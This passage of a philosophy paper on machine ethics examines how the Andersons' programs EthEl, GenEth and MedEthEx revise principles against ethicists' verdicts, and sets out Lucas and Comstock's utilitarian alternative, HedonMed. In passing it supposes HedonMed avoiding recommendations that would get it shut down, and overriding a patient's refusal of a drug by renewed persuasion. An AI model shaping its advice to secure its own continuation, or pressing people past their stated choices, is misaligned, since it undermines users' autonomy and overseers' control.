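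Under this scheme, an ethicist's disagreement would never be enough to change a rule without a mistake in the reasoning or the facts. But the result depends on how broadly the reasons are described. Hooker and Kim give the example of an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to an appointment with the boss. The plan passes if it is described that narrowly, because the situation is rare, but fails if it is described as using the siren whenever it is important to be on time. They require the most general description that is true of the driver's reasoning, but identifying that description seems to leave room for the kind of judgment they wanted to remove.

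### The utilitarian objection

In *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) defend satisficing utilitarianism, on which an action is right if its consequences for happiness are good enough, even if they aren't the best possible. The Andersons favor Ross's duties partly because these allow "needed exceptions" to any single principle. Lucas and Comstock reply that this may beg the question, since a theory should decide whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified. On this view, a counterexample might show that the ethicist is wrong and the rule is right.

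Lucas and Comstock imagine a program, HedonMed, that starts with the same expert judgments as the Andersons' eldercare program, EthEl, but moves away from them as it gathers information about what makes people happy. They admit that any such program has to begin with intuitions. They also expect HedonMed to avoid recommendations that would make its users shut it down, so expert opinion would still limit its recommendations. Still, they have identified a gap in GenEth, which changes the principle to fit each new verdict unless one of its checks fails. Rawls's method allows a well-supported principle to overturn a verdict, but GenEth leaves that decision entirely to the ethicist.

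One account of EthEl describes it as adding up each action's scores and picking the action with the higher total. The Andersons' programs don't work this way. In MedEthEx's four training cases, plain addition gives the preferred actions totals of −5, 0, 2 and 2, so it gets the antibiotic case wrong and ties in the virus case.

The antibiotic case is also where the two theories are most likely to disagree. HedonMed would override autonomy when a patient's welfare required it, so it would presumably try again to persuade a patient who refuses a life-saving drug on religious grounds. If the ethicist withdrew the antibiotic verdict, weights of 2, 2 and 3 would reproduce the other three verdicts without rescoring. A utilitarian who rejects the antibiotic verdict therefore does not need clauses for this dilemma on MedEthEx's original scale.
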